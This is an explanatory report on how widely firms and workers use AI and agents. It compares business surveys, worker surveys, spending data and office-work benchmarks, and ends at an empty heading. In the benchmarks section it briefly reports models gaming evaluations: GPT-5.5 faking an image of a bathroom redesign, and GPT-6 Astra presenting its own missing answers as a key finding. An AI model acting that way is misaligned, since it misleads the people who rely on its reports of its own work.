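McKinsey's commercial interest can't fully explain its high figure, because central banks also get high figures when they ask managers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The researchers work at universities and at institutions such as the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The American data come from the Atlanta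 bank's regular survey of US executives. Allen reports that in November 2025, according to that survey, 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

### Counting firms and counting workers

The Atlanta figure describes workers, while the Census figure describes firms, and that alone can make the two figures very different. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 1,000 employees each. If 18 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, then 26% of firms use it, but those firms employ 8,180 of the economy's 10,900 workers, or 75%.

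Other surveys of the same 100 firms would give different answers, all of them accurate. If half the staff at each adopting firm use AI, a survey of workers would find that 37.5% use it. A survey of equal numbers of small and large firms would report an adoption rate of 50%, the average of 20% and 80%.

The real US economy is just as lopsided. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ 26.6% of workers, while firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% and employ 56.2%. Allen thinks the most important reason the surveys disagree is that they count and sample different things.

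Weighting firms by employment may matter less than Allen suggests. For the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a Census rate of 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The weighting therefore closes only 14 of the 60 points between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions and from who answers them. The Census Bureau asks only about the previous two weeks. Allen suggests that its respondents may also still take the question to be about extensive use, which the Bureau designed the original wording to capture. About 10% to 11% of the Bureau's respondents say they don't know. Senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. Some firms may also answer no even though their staff use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI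 for tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function.

The Census figure is the better guide to how many firms use AI, and the Atlanta figure is a reasonable upper limit on how many workers could have access to it. Neither is a good measure of agent use, because a firm can answer yes if its marketing department uses one chatbot.

### Agents by function

Three sources break the answers down by function. Tinkoff and colleagues asked organizations how far they had got with agents, which they defined as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". The first column of figures below gives the share of all their respondents who said they were scaling agents in each function. The second column comes from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that also advises clients on AI, as reported in Process Excellence Network's *AI agent adoption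 surges as businesses gain confidence in technology*. The last column shows where US firms that use AI put it to work. It covers AI of every kind, so it gives context for the agent figures but isn't directly comparable with them.

| Function | Scaling agents, mid-2026 | Department uses agents, third quarter of 2025 | AI of any kind, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 12% | 95% | 41% |
| Knowledge management | 11% | – | – |
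| Software engineering | 10% | – | – |
| Marketing and sales | 5–9% | – | 52% |
| Strategy | 5–9%, with corporate finance | – | 45% |
| Operations | 5–9% | 89% | – |
| Risk | 5–9%, with legal and compliance | 66% | – |
| Human resources, supply chain, product development | 5–9% each | – | – |
| Manufacturing | 3% | – | Among the lowest |

KPMG's percentages can't refer to all the organizations it surveyed, since only 42% of them had deployed any agents. If they refer only to organizations that had, then about 40% of the whole sample used agents in technology departments, 37% in operations and 28% in risk management. These shares are still far above McKinsey's, partly because KPMG counted any deployment, while McKinsey's column counts only organizations that had reached the scaling phase.

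Manufacturing lags most clearly. Bonney and colleagues likewise found that firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing. Office functions such as finance, legal work and human resources also trail IT, but by less than one might expect. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a gap of one percentage point between IT and knowledge management, the work of organizing and finding a firm's information.

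Software engineering doesn't stand out in this survey. About 40% of respondents at organizations with revenue above $1 billion, and 22% at smaller ones, were scaling agents in at least one function, which comes to roughly 29% of the sample. The shares scaling agents in each of the eleven functions add up to 84%, so an organization that scales agents does so in about three functions on average, and software engineering is often not one of them.

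The survey results and Anthropic's finding that software makes up nearly half of agent activity can both be true, because the surveys measure how widely firms have introduced agents and Anthropic's records measure how much those agents do. If one firm has an agent that answers twenty questions a day about its leave policy, and another has five hundred engineers running coding agents all day, McKinsey counts one firm for human resources and one for software engineering. The first firm would hardly appear in Anthropic's tool calls.

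Managers' answers also depend on how surveys name the technology. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations were scaling "software coding agents", but only 10% said they were scaling agents in software engineering. Some respondents may think of a coding assistant as a tool for programmers rather than an agent that plans its own work. Others may use coding agents in IT or product development instead of software engineering.

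Averages hide how concentrated agent use is in software engineering at technology companies. The rate there was 24% in McKinsey's 2025 survey, the highest for any function in any industry (*Agentic AI advances*). Healthcare organizations used agents most in knowledge management, at 14%, and media and telecom companies used them in service operations at a rate of 16%. Use again varied by industry in the 2026 survey. Consumer goods companies and retailers used agents most in marketing and sales, and advanced manufacturers used them in supply chains and production. Firms seem to start with the function closest to their main business, which for technology companies is software.

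Surveys by companies that sell agents give a more favorable picture. For Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States in late 2025. About 90% of their organizations used AI to help with coding, and 86% used coding agents for production code. Outside coding, 60% named data analysis and report generation among the uses with the most impact, and 48% named the automation of internal processes. Only 16% had agents that ran processes across several teams. The respondents were engineering leaders and IT executives, who would likely know about coding agents at their firms but may know much less about what other departments, such as legal, do.

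### Answers that change from quarter to quarter

KPMG's quarterly survey of senior leaders at large US companies shows how unstable answers about agent use can be. In KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025), 42% of organizations had deployed at least some agents in the third quarter of 2025, up from 11% in the first. The figure fell to 26% in the fourth quarter, according to Vishnyakova's *Context Engineering* (2026). It's unlikely that more than a third of the companies with agents switched them off within three months.

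Chance could explain part of the fall. KPMG surveyed only 130 leaders, and the difference between two random samples of that size could easily be off by 11 points in either direction, but the fall was 16 points. The meaning of "deployed" probably shifted too. According to Vishnyakova, the drop came as leaders moved from pilots to production-grade systems. A company with one pilot could have answered yes in September and no in December if its managers had come to think that only a finished system counts.

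In 2026 the share went back up. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that agent deployment stayed above 50% in the second quarter, when the sample had grown to 204 leaders. In *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, Blake (2026) reports 62% for the third quarter, up from 53% in the second. The 62% covers companies "deploying or developing" agents, which includes those still building their first one, so it isn't comparable with the 42% and the 26%. The series supports the view that large companies' interest in agents has grown a great deal since early 2025, but it doesn't support any precise rate of growth.

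Surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, showed an even sharper swing within one month. It asked its readers and panel members whether their organizations let agents change live systems after automated checks, with no human review. Among those whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 75% said in July 2026 that they already allowed this for some changes or would build systems for it within a year. That share fell to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

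The 56% is made up of 32% that already allowed such changes, though only for certain low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were building toward allowing them. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

VentureBeat surveyed different volunteers each month. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 53% of August's group, compared with 44% in July, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the share among such people also fell, from 88% to 61%. The sample was small, with only about 118 of August's 140 respondents working at organizations with autonomous agents. Firms may well have grown more cautious over the summer, but a survey like this can't measure by how much.

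About two in five of these organizations plan to keep a person in charge of approving changes to code and systems, even though this is the kind of work where agents are most common. They have some reason to, since 61% of respondents whose organizations test agents before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests in the past year and then caused a failure that customers noticed.

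### Effects on profit

Growing use of AI has not led to more reports of profit from it. In McKinsey's surveys, 39% of respondents attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI in 2025 and 37% did in 2026, which McKinsey treats as unchanged. In both years, only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. Meanwhile, 80% of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs said it had made them more productive.

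Yotzov and colleagues found even less effect. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, though on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The two surveys measure different things, and a firm could earn a little more from AI without its executives noticing a change in productivity. But in both, most firms have yet to see a financial effect, and the reasons may lie as much in how firms work as in the technology.

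By contrast, 80% of the technical leaders in Anthropic's survey said their investments in agents had already brought measurable returns. They may be right about their own projects, because a coding agent can save an engineering team many hours without visibly changing the company's profit, especially if the team uses the time to build more software. But technical leaders may also have chosen the agents themselves, which would give them a reason to report success.

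In McKinsey's survey, respondents reported cost savings from AI most often in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing, rather than in software engineering. McKinsey asked about savings only if a respondent's organization already used AI in that function. Manufacturing is also the function where the fewest organizations are scaling agents, so factories may be saving money with older kinds of AI, such as demand forecasts or cameras that spot defects. Software engineering ranked higher for revenue gains, third behind marketing and sales and behind product development.

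### What firms pay for

Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense-management software, uses its customers' transactions to calculate the Ramp AI Index, the share of businesses that paid for an AI product or service during the month. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses. It stood at 55.9% in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* by Benaich (2026), who runs the investment firm Air Street Capital.

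Ramp's figure of 55.9% is more than twice the Census rate for about the same time, even though it leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. The most likely reason is that Ramp's customers are not typical. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, and a small builder or corner shop has little need for software that tracks staff spending. Some businesses may also pay for subscriptions that nobody uses, which would raise Ramp's figure but not the Census rate.

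The St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, summarizes Ramp's index in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The information sector has the highest adoption rate, followed closely by finance and insurance. The Census Bureau found the same order. Healthcare ranks below manufacturing and retail in Ramp's data, but in the Census data for early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, more than the national average. Doctors' offices may get much of their AI through medical records software they already buy, where Ramp can't detect it.

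The index also tracks which AI companies businesses pay. OpenAI's share has leveled off since late 2025, while Anthropic's grew sharply in early 2026, and Anthropic now has more paying businesses than any other provider in the index. Claude Code may have driven that growth, but this can't be confirmed from the index because it doesn't include how much a business spends or which department uses the product. A law firm with one Claude subscription counts as much as a software company that spends millions of dollars a year on coding agents.

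How much firms spend probably depends more on their use of agents than on the number of users. Agent-based workflows need five to thirty times as much computing as chatbot queries, according to a McKinsey estimate that Blake cites. Suppose 200 office workers each ask a chatbot ten questions a day, and ten programmers each give an agent twenty tasks a day. If each question takes one unit of computing, the office workers use 2,000 units. At thirty units per task, the programmers use 6,000 units, or 75% of the total, despite being about 5% of users. At five units per task, they use 1,000 units, or a third of the total. The same arithmetic would apply to clerks who gave agents invoices to process all day, so heavy spending on coding would partly reflect programmers being the first to use agents heavily.

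Michael Chui, who co-wrote McKinsey's 2026 report, describes a similar split in how finance chiefs think about costs. Companies increasingly treat chatbots as a routine expense like office software, while coding agents and complex reasoning use so many tokens that total costs rise even as the price per token falls. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their organization's use of AI, and the share was highest in technology companies, at 25%. Organizations that reported the largest gains from AI were about three times as likely as the others to say costs had limited their use of coding agents. For other AI tools, the two groups were about equally likely to report such limits.

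Allen suggests that token use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify current investment in AI. If so, AI companies could prosper for some time without the wider adoption they call for.

Many large companies have only a rough idea of what they spend on AI. In KPMG's surveys, their average yearly AI budget was $124 million, yet only 26% of organizations could see in real time what running AI at scale cost them. Blake reports that in the third quarter of 2026, about 93% had gone over budget. Managers who learn the total only when the bill arrives are unlikely to know how much came from sales and how much from engineering.

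Money spent on coding can also serve other departments. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The share was highest among technology companies, at 41%. If the manufacturer has an engineer build invoice-matching software with a coding agent instead of buying it, the cost goes to the engineering budget and the agent's work counts as coding, but the accounts clerks use the software.

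## How far individuals use reasoning models and agents

Surveys of firms count a company as an AI user even if most of its staff never use AI. The polling organization Gallup instead surveys a random sample of US employees. According to Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% said in August 2026 that they used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day.

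That 16% includes both an engineer who directs coding agents all day and a clerk who has a chatbot polish a few emails each day. Measuring how much people rely on AI requires data on hours of use or on which features they turn on.

### Use by job and rank

People who use AI at work are using it more regularly. In August 2025, 45% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Daily users therefore made up about 22% of all AI users, and their share rose to about 30% in a year.

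Daily AI use is most common in technology, at 44%, followed by finance at 29% and professional services at 24%. In the other seven industries that Gallup tracks, it ranges from 8% to 17%. Senior people also use AI more often. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of leaders used it at least a few times a week, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of employees who don't manage anyone.

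The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, measures generative AI use by occupation and task. It shows each worker the ten most important tasks that O\*NET lists for their occupation and asks which ones they do and which ones generative AI helps with. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) pools four rounds of the survey from August 2025 to May 2026. About 81% of computer programmers and 79% of software developers used generative AI for work, but so did 80% of public relations specialists, personal financial advisors and chief executives.

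A financial advisor is as likely as a software developer to use AI at all, yet coding dominates the records of agent use. The difference must come from which tools people use and how much work they give them.

Bick and colleagues call current use of generative AI "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use it, but the highest rate for any single task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. The rate for designing websites or web applications is 55%.

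Receptionists and information clerks have one of the lowest rates of any occupation, at 7.6%. *The Delegation Divide* rated receptionists among the workers whose tasks agents could most often do alone. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers' use may be low because they have modest technical skills and face rules on compliance and data privacy. People with a lot of autonomy tend to use AI more than ratings of their tasks would predict, perhaps because they don't have to ask anyone's permission.

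The same study casts doubt on some of the usage records. Bick and colleagues compared their task data with classified chats from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Most people edit as part of a larger task, such as drafting a contract, and a classifier can't identify the user's occupation from the chat alone. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation scores built on chat data are probably inaccurate, including those in the Anthropic study that introduced observed exposure. Their own survey can't replace the records, because it measures how many people use AI for a task but not how much of the task AI does.

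### Hours of use

The survey also asks how long people use generative AI. Respondents choose from ranges, so Bick, Blandin and Deming take the midpoint between the fewest and most hours their answers allow. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, published by the St. Louis Fed, reports the results for the second quarter of 2026. In the week before the survey, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work, but AI had assisted only 6.3% of all work hours.

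If users work about as many hours as other people, AI assisted roughly 16% of their work hours, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. Survey respondents estimated how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI. These savings come to 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.4% in late 2024, according to data in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Dividing by the share of workers who use AI gives a little over two hours a week per user.

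The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are using AI more. But Bick and colleagues found that average weekly hours among people who use it for work had stayed flat since November 2024. Most of the growth in AI-assisted hours seems to have come from new users. Experienced users may still have increased their hours if newcomers who use AI lightly pulled the average down.

Individuals also differ widely around the average of two hours. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 US workers in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% used AI for work less than once a month. About a third said it saved them at least an hour a week, and the 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The share saving at least an hour a week was 74% in information and technology, 54% in banking and finance, and 26% in health care and social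 assistance. The respondents were volunteers from online panels, who may be more comfortable with software than most workers, and estimates of what would have happened without AI are hard to check.

Weekly use of generative AI at work in South Korea is close to the latest US figure. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 51.8% of workers there had used generative AI for their jobs at some point, but only 37.4% had done so in the previous week. More than a quarter of those who had tried it at work had therefore not used it that week.

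### Who turns on reasoning

These surveys don't distinguish reasoning models from plain chatbots, and many workers could not say which they had used. AI companies can tell from their records. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025) reported that 19% of monthly ChatGPT Enterprise users had never used the data analysis tool and 14% had never used reasoning. Among daily users, the figures were 3% and 1%. So the people who had never tried these features were mostly occasional users, and some of them may have had no need for either.

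The "never used" figure also leaves out people who barely use reasoning, because anyone who tried it even once counts as having used it. Message counts are more informative. OpenAI found that workers at the 95th percentile of use sent six times as many messages as the median worker, and 17 times as many coding messages. Outside engineering, IT and research, coding messages had risen by 36% in six months. Some accountants and marketers had apparently begun to ask for scripts and formulas, but the growth rate doesn't show how many without a starting level.

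The spread in messages is close to the sevenfold gap in reasoning that OpenAI reported a month later in its texts on the capability overhang. If reasoning use is lognormally distributed, as is common for such data, the top 5% of subscribers would account for about a third of it. Many products have a similar spread, so the spread alone is not a sign of an overhang.

Few ordinary ChatGPT users used reasoning models until OpenAI changed the product. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August 2025 that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan from 7% to 24%. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which could decide when to reason. Before that, people had to pick a reasoning model from a menu. People's work can't have changed much in those few days, so many had probably not used reasoning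 earlier because they had to select it or had little access to it. Some of the rise may have come from curiosity about a new model.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had stopped switching models automatically for people on its free and cheapest paid plans and had made a faster model their default. Altman's 7% figure therefore comes from an arrangement that OpenAI has since dropped.

More recently, Anthropic found in its June 2026 Economic Index that people turned on extended thinking, Claude's setting for longer reasoning, about as often for low-paid work as for high-paid work. They used it in 31% of work conversations about tasks from the lowest-paid third of occupations and 34% of those about tasks from the highest-paid third. These are shares of conversations and Altman's were shares of people, so the figures can't show a trend, but reasoning was not rare in work conversations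 with Claude.

The choice of model varied much more by product. Opus, a more capable and expensive class of Claude model than Sonnet, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. Price and subscription limits probably explain part of this. Even so, people who judge AI by their experience with chat are often judging a weaker model than the one programmers use.

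### How many people use agents

Codex had five million weekly users in June 2026, equal to roughly 0.6% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT every week in October 2025, by OpenAI's count. The share of people who use any agent is higher, since ChatGPT has its own agent features and other companies also sell agents, but it is probably a small minority.

Gallup does not ask about agents by name. The closest it comes is asking AI users what they use AI for. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of AI users used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, 16% for coding assistance and 16% for automation. Since 52% of employees used AI at all, about 8% of employees used it for coding and about 8% for automation, and some did both. The share using coding agents is probably no higher than 8%, because pasting an error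 message into a chatbot also counts as coding assistance.

Among employees who used AI at least a few times a week, 22% used it for coding, against 8% of those who used it less often. These frequent users made up 30% of employees and infrequent users 22%, so about four in five of the people who used AI for coding were frequent users. Because most people who code with AI use AI often, coding can make up nearly half of agent activity even though only one in six AI users at work uses it for coding.

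People who used AI for coding or automation were also the most likely to report a positive effect on their productivity, at 77% in each group, compared with 65% of those who used it for search. Some of this modest gap may reflect the kind of person who sets up an automation. In Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, frequent users said they now spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how much they collaborate or in the mental effort their work takes.

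### What people think AI could do in their jobs

Anthropic's figures for reported exposure come from its Economic Index Survey, which began in April 2026. Claude users chose one of five bands, from "almost none" of their tasks to "nearly all". Anthropic then linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 sessions per person, leaving out anyone with fewer than five sessions.

These answers fall between observed and theoretical exposure, which may mean that workers know of abilities they don't use. Theoretical exposure includes tasks that AI could only speed up, while Anthropic's respondents counted what AI could finish alone. An accountant could therefore agree with every theoretical rating and still give a lower number, so the lower answers don't necessarily mean that workers think the theoretical ratings are too generous.

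Workers with at least 15 years of experience put the share of tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgment and knowledge of the situation. Very experienced workers were especially likely to also mention building trust and managing people.

People who delegated more to Claude, or used Claude Code for more of their sessions, gave higher estimates. Anthropic offers two explanations. Handing over whole tasks may teach people what AI can do, or people who already believe in AI may be more willing to hand tasks over. The first would support the idea of an overhang, because it would mean that people who only chat underrate the tool. But experienced workers, who know the job best, rate AI lower, which is a reason for caution. The survey doesn't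 show which group is right. Its respondents also differ from the workforce. About 30% are in computing occupations, which make up 4% of US employment, and only 12% are women.

More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. Software engineers and construction managers expected about the same increase, though from different starting points.

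Anthropic has also compared its own staff, who use agents about as heavily as anyone, with the general public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 59% of staff said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now.

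If so, the public and Anthropic's staff differ less in what they know about AI's abilities than in how much time AI saves them and what they expect from it. Employed adults expected AI to be able to do an average of 28% of their own work by 2030, and staff expected 75%. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that people direct interactively. Staff may save more time because they have reorganized their days around agents. But many also write software, where agents work best, and all work for a company that depends on AI progressing quickly.

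### What self-reports miss

Workers can report only the AI they notice. According to Kemp, about one in five US employees didn't know whether their employer had brought in AI tools. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because someone whose email program suggests sentences may not think of it as generative AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which uses a 2024 survey of working conditions in Europe, has the same limitation. Its rates of AI use still correlate strongly (0.86) with the share of firms using AI across 303 combinations of country and industry, so workers' answers seem reliable for ranking industries even if the levels are too low.

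Some people also hide their use. Resultsense (2025), summarizing Anthropic's 2025 interviews with 1,250 professionals, writes that they use AI more than they admit and feel conflicted about it. In the survey Rainie and Anderson (2026) conducted for *Human Purpose in Peril*, 39% of language model users said they sometimes felt they were cheating by using a chatbot. The survey also found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the previous week, so many people have a tool they could use for work without telling anyone. Anonymous surveys should capture more of this hidden use than employers' records, which don't include personal accounts.

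Other errors make the figures too high. Employees who think their managers want them to use AI may exaggerate how much they use it, and people who enjoy a tool may overestimate the hours it saves.

Agents that run in the background are the hardest for workers to report. If an agent matches a clerk's invoices overnight, the clerk could truthfully tell Gallup that they never use AI.

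## How well agents do office work in tests

If agents could not do finance or sales work, firms would have a simple reason to keep them out of it. Tests are the best evidence on whether they can, but the best models of late 2026 score anywhere from 12% to nearly 98%, depending on what the testers ask for and how they grade the answers.

### How testers build and grade a task

To test agents on the manufacturer's invoices, a researcher would write a request, such as "settle this week's disputed invoices", build copies of the purchasing database, the warehouse log and the mailbox, and decide what counts as success. Each agent would then get several tries, because an agent that settles a dispute on one run may get it wrong on the next.

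Grading is easy when a task has one right result. For the bracket invoice, a short program can check that the payment is on hold and that the message to the supplier gives the sum owed as $1,748. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test that takes place in a simulated workplace, uses such checks. Its designers compute from the company's records and rules which facts a message must contain, who should receive it and how each record should look at the end. These checks are easy to repeat, but they miss faults that the designers did not foresee, so a rude message that gives the right sum might well pass.

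Reports and drawings have no single right version, so testers ask people to judge them, either against a list of requirements (a rubric) or side by side with a professional's work. Because this is slow and expensive, testers are tempted to have a model do it instead. The Center for AI Safety tried this on its test of freelance work, as it reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It tuned an AI judge until the judge accepted about the same share of older models' projects as people did, roughly 3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while people had accepted 6.25%.

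In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The actual design was misshapen, but only a judge that opened the 3D file would have noticed. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so scores like these are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how good each one is.

### Single documents and whole projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is probably the test closest to ordinary desk work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own kind of work, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Others in the same occupation then compared the AI's document with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, from fall 2025, the best model equaled or beat the expert in just under half of the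 comparisons. By that December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

Agents do much worse on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 240 freelance projects that includes 3D design, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. At launch in October 2025, the best agent passed on six projects, or 2.5%. Close to half of the early failures were work of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete.

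The best score had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026, when the center tested Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, gives 16.1%. Part of the rise may come from a better setup. In the newer tests, a second agent criticizes the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The center allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run and would otherwise have run out of money before finishing.

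One model, GPT-5.2, took both tests. It matched or beat experts in about 71% of GDPval comparisons and passed 2.5% of the freelance projects. Each GDPval task requires a single deliverable and comes with the material for it, while many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate graphical software and deliver a complete set of files. The length of the work doesn't seem to explain the difference, because agents did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer.

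GDPval is closer to the accounts department's work in subject, but the Remote Labor Index is closer in what it requires, which is a finished job that somebody would pay for. The GDPval score is somewhat encouraging for a clerk who wants a draft to correct, but the Remote Labor Index score is more relevant to a manager who wants to stop checking invoices.

### A working day in a simulated company

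Neither test requires an agent to notice that something needs doing or to deal with colleagues, so several teams have built simulations of whole companies.

*AutoBuddy* uses a description of a business to generate its staff, their job histories, projects and access rights, and then fills mailboxes, chats, calendars and shared files to match. The agent works for one employee and can act only through tools, which include simulated customer-support, sales and finance systems. *AutoBuddy* also tests whether the agent finds the tasks by itself.

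*CoworkerBench* (2026) adds interruptions from colleagues. In one task, the agent is a financial analyst who must send the finance chief slides for the board by 4 p.m. At 9:45 a.m., someone presses the analyst for an early answer, and an agent that replies "Most likely yes" fails one of the nine checks. A plain chatbot could write the slides, but this check tests whether the agent holds back when it should.

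The strongest result so far comes from ORGWorld, a test of simulated nine-hour workdays in which agents must keep up with changing duties and follow the organization's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The best model can therefore do much of the office work in this test. The difference between models is just as important, since a firm that gives its agents a cheap or old model may get one that completes less than 20% of the days.

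Agents also have to use offices' existing programs, many of which they can operate only by looking at the screen and clicking. OSWorld 2.0 tests this skill. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. A clerk might well be faster, though agents can do such tasks overnight.

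### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are much more widely known than any of these tests, and people often take them as a measure of what AI can do in general. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the time people needed. The curve has roughly the form

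*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%. With a horizon of 27 hours and *k* = 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a model would succeed on 91% of tasks that take people 2.7 hours and on 25% of tasks that take them 81 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The older set of tasks had become too easy. METR (2026) had expanded it to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR considered any estimate above 16 hours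 unreliable.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that an agent can do 27 hours of bookkeeping. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. When the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate horizons for its freelance projects, the method failed because it assumes that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but took only minutes to finish coding or digital art that takes people hours.

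The human times also come from people who are new to the project, such as new hires or contractors. An experienced clerk who already knows the supplier would settle the bracket dispute much faster than METR's human times suggest, so the agent is further behind that clerk than its time horizon indicates.

Even for technical work, the horizons may be too long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam, a commentator, estimated the benchmark horizons from another index of model ability, and the internal data may cover messier jobs than METR would include. Still, errors in that estimate would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

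### An organization tests agents on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work, so it doesn't have to invent realistic ones. In the first full round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

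Hong and colleagues count this as failure, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that matter. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the write-up could have believed it.

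In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, with graders scoring the work by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a poor sign for firms that hope to have agents check each other.

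Epoch's standard is demanding, and its staff do unusual work. Its average also leaves out work that models have mastered, because Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Earlier in the year, AI had failed at every part of the job that an Epoch researcher tried to hand over.

### Getting it right every time

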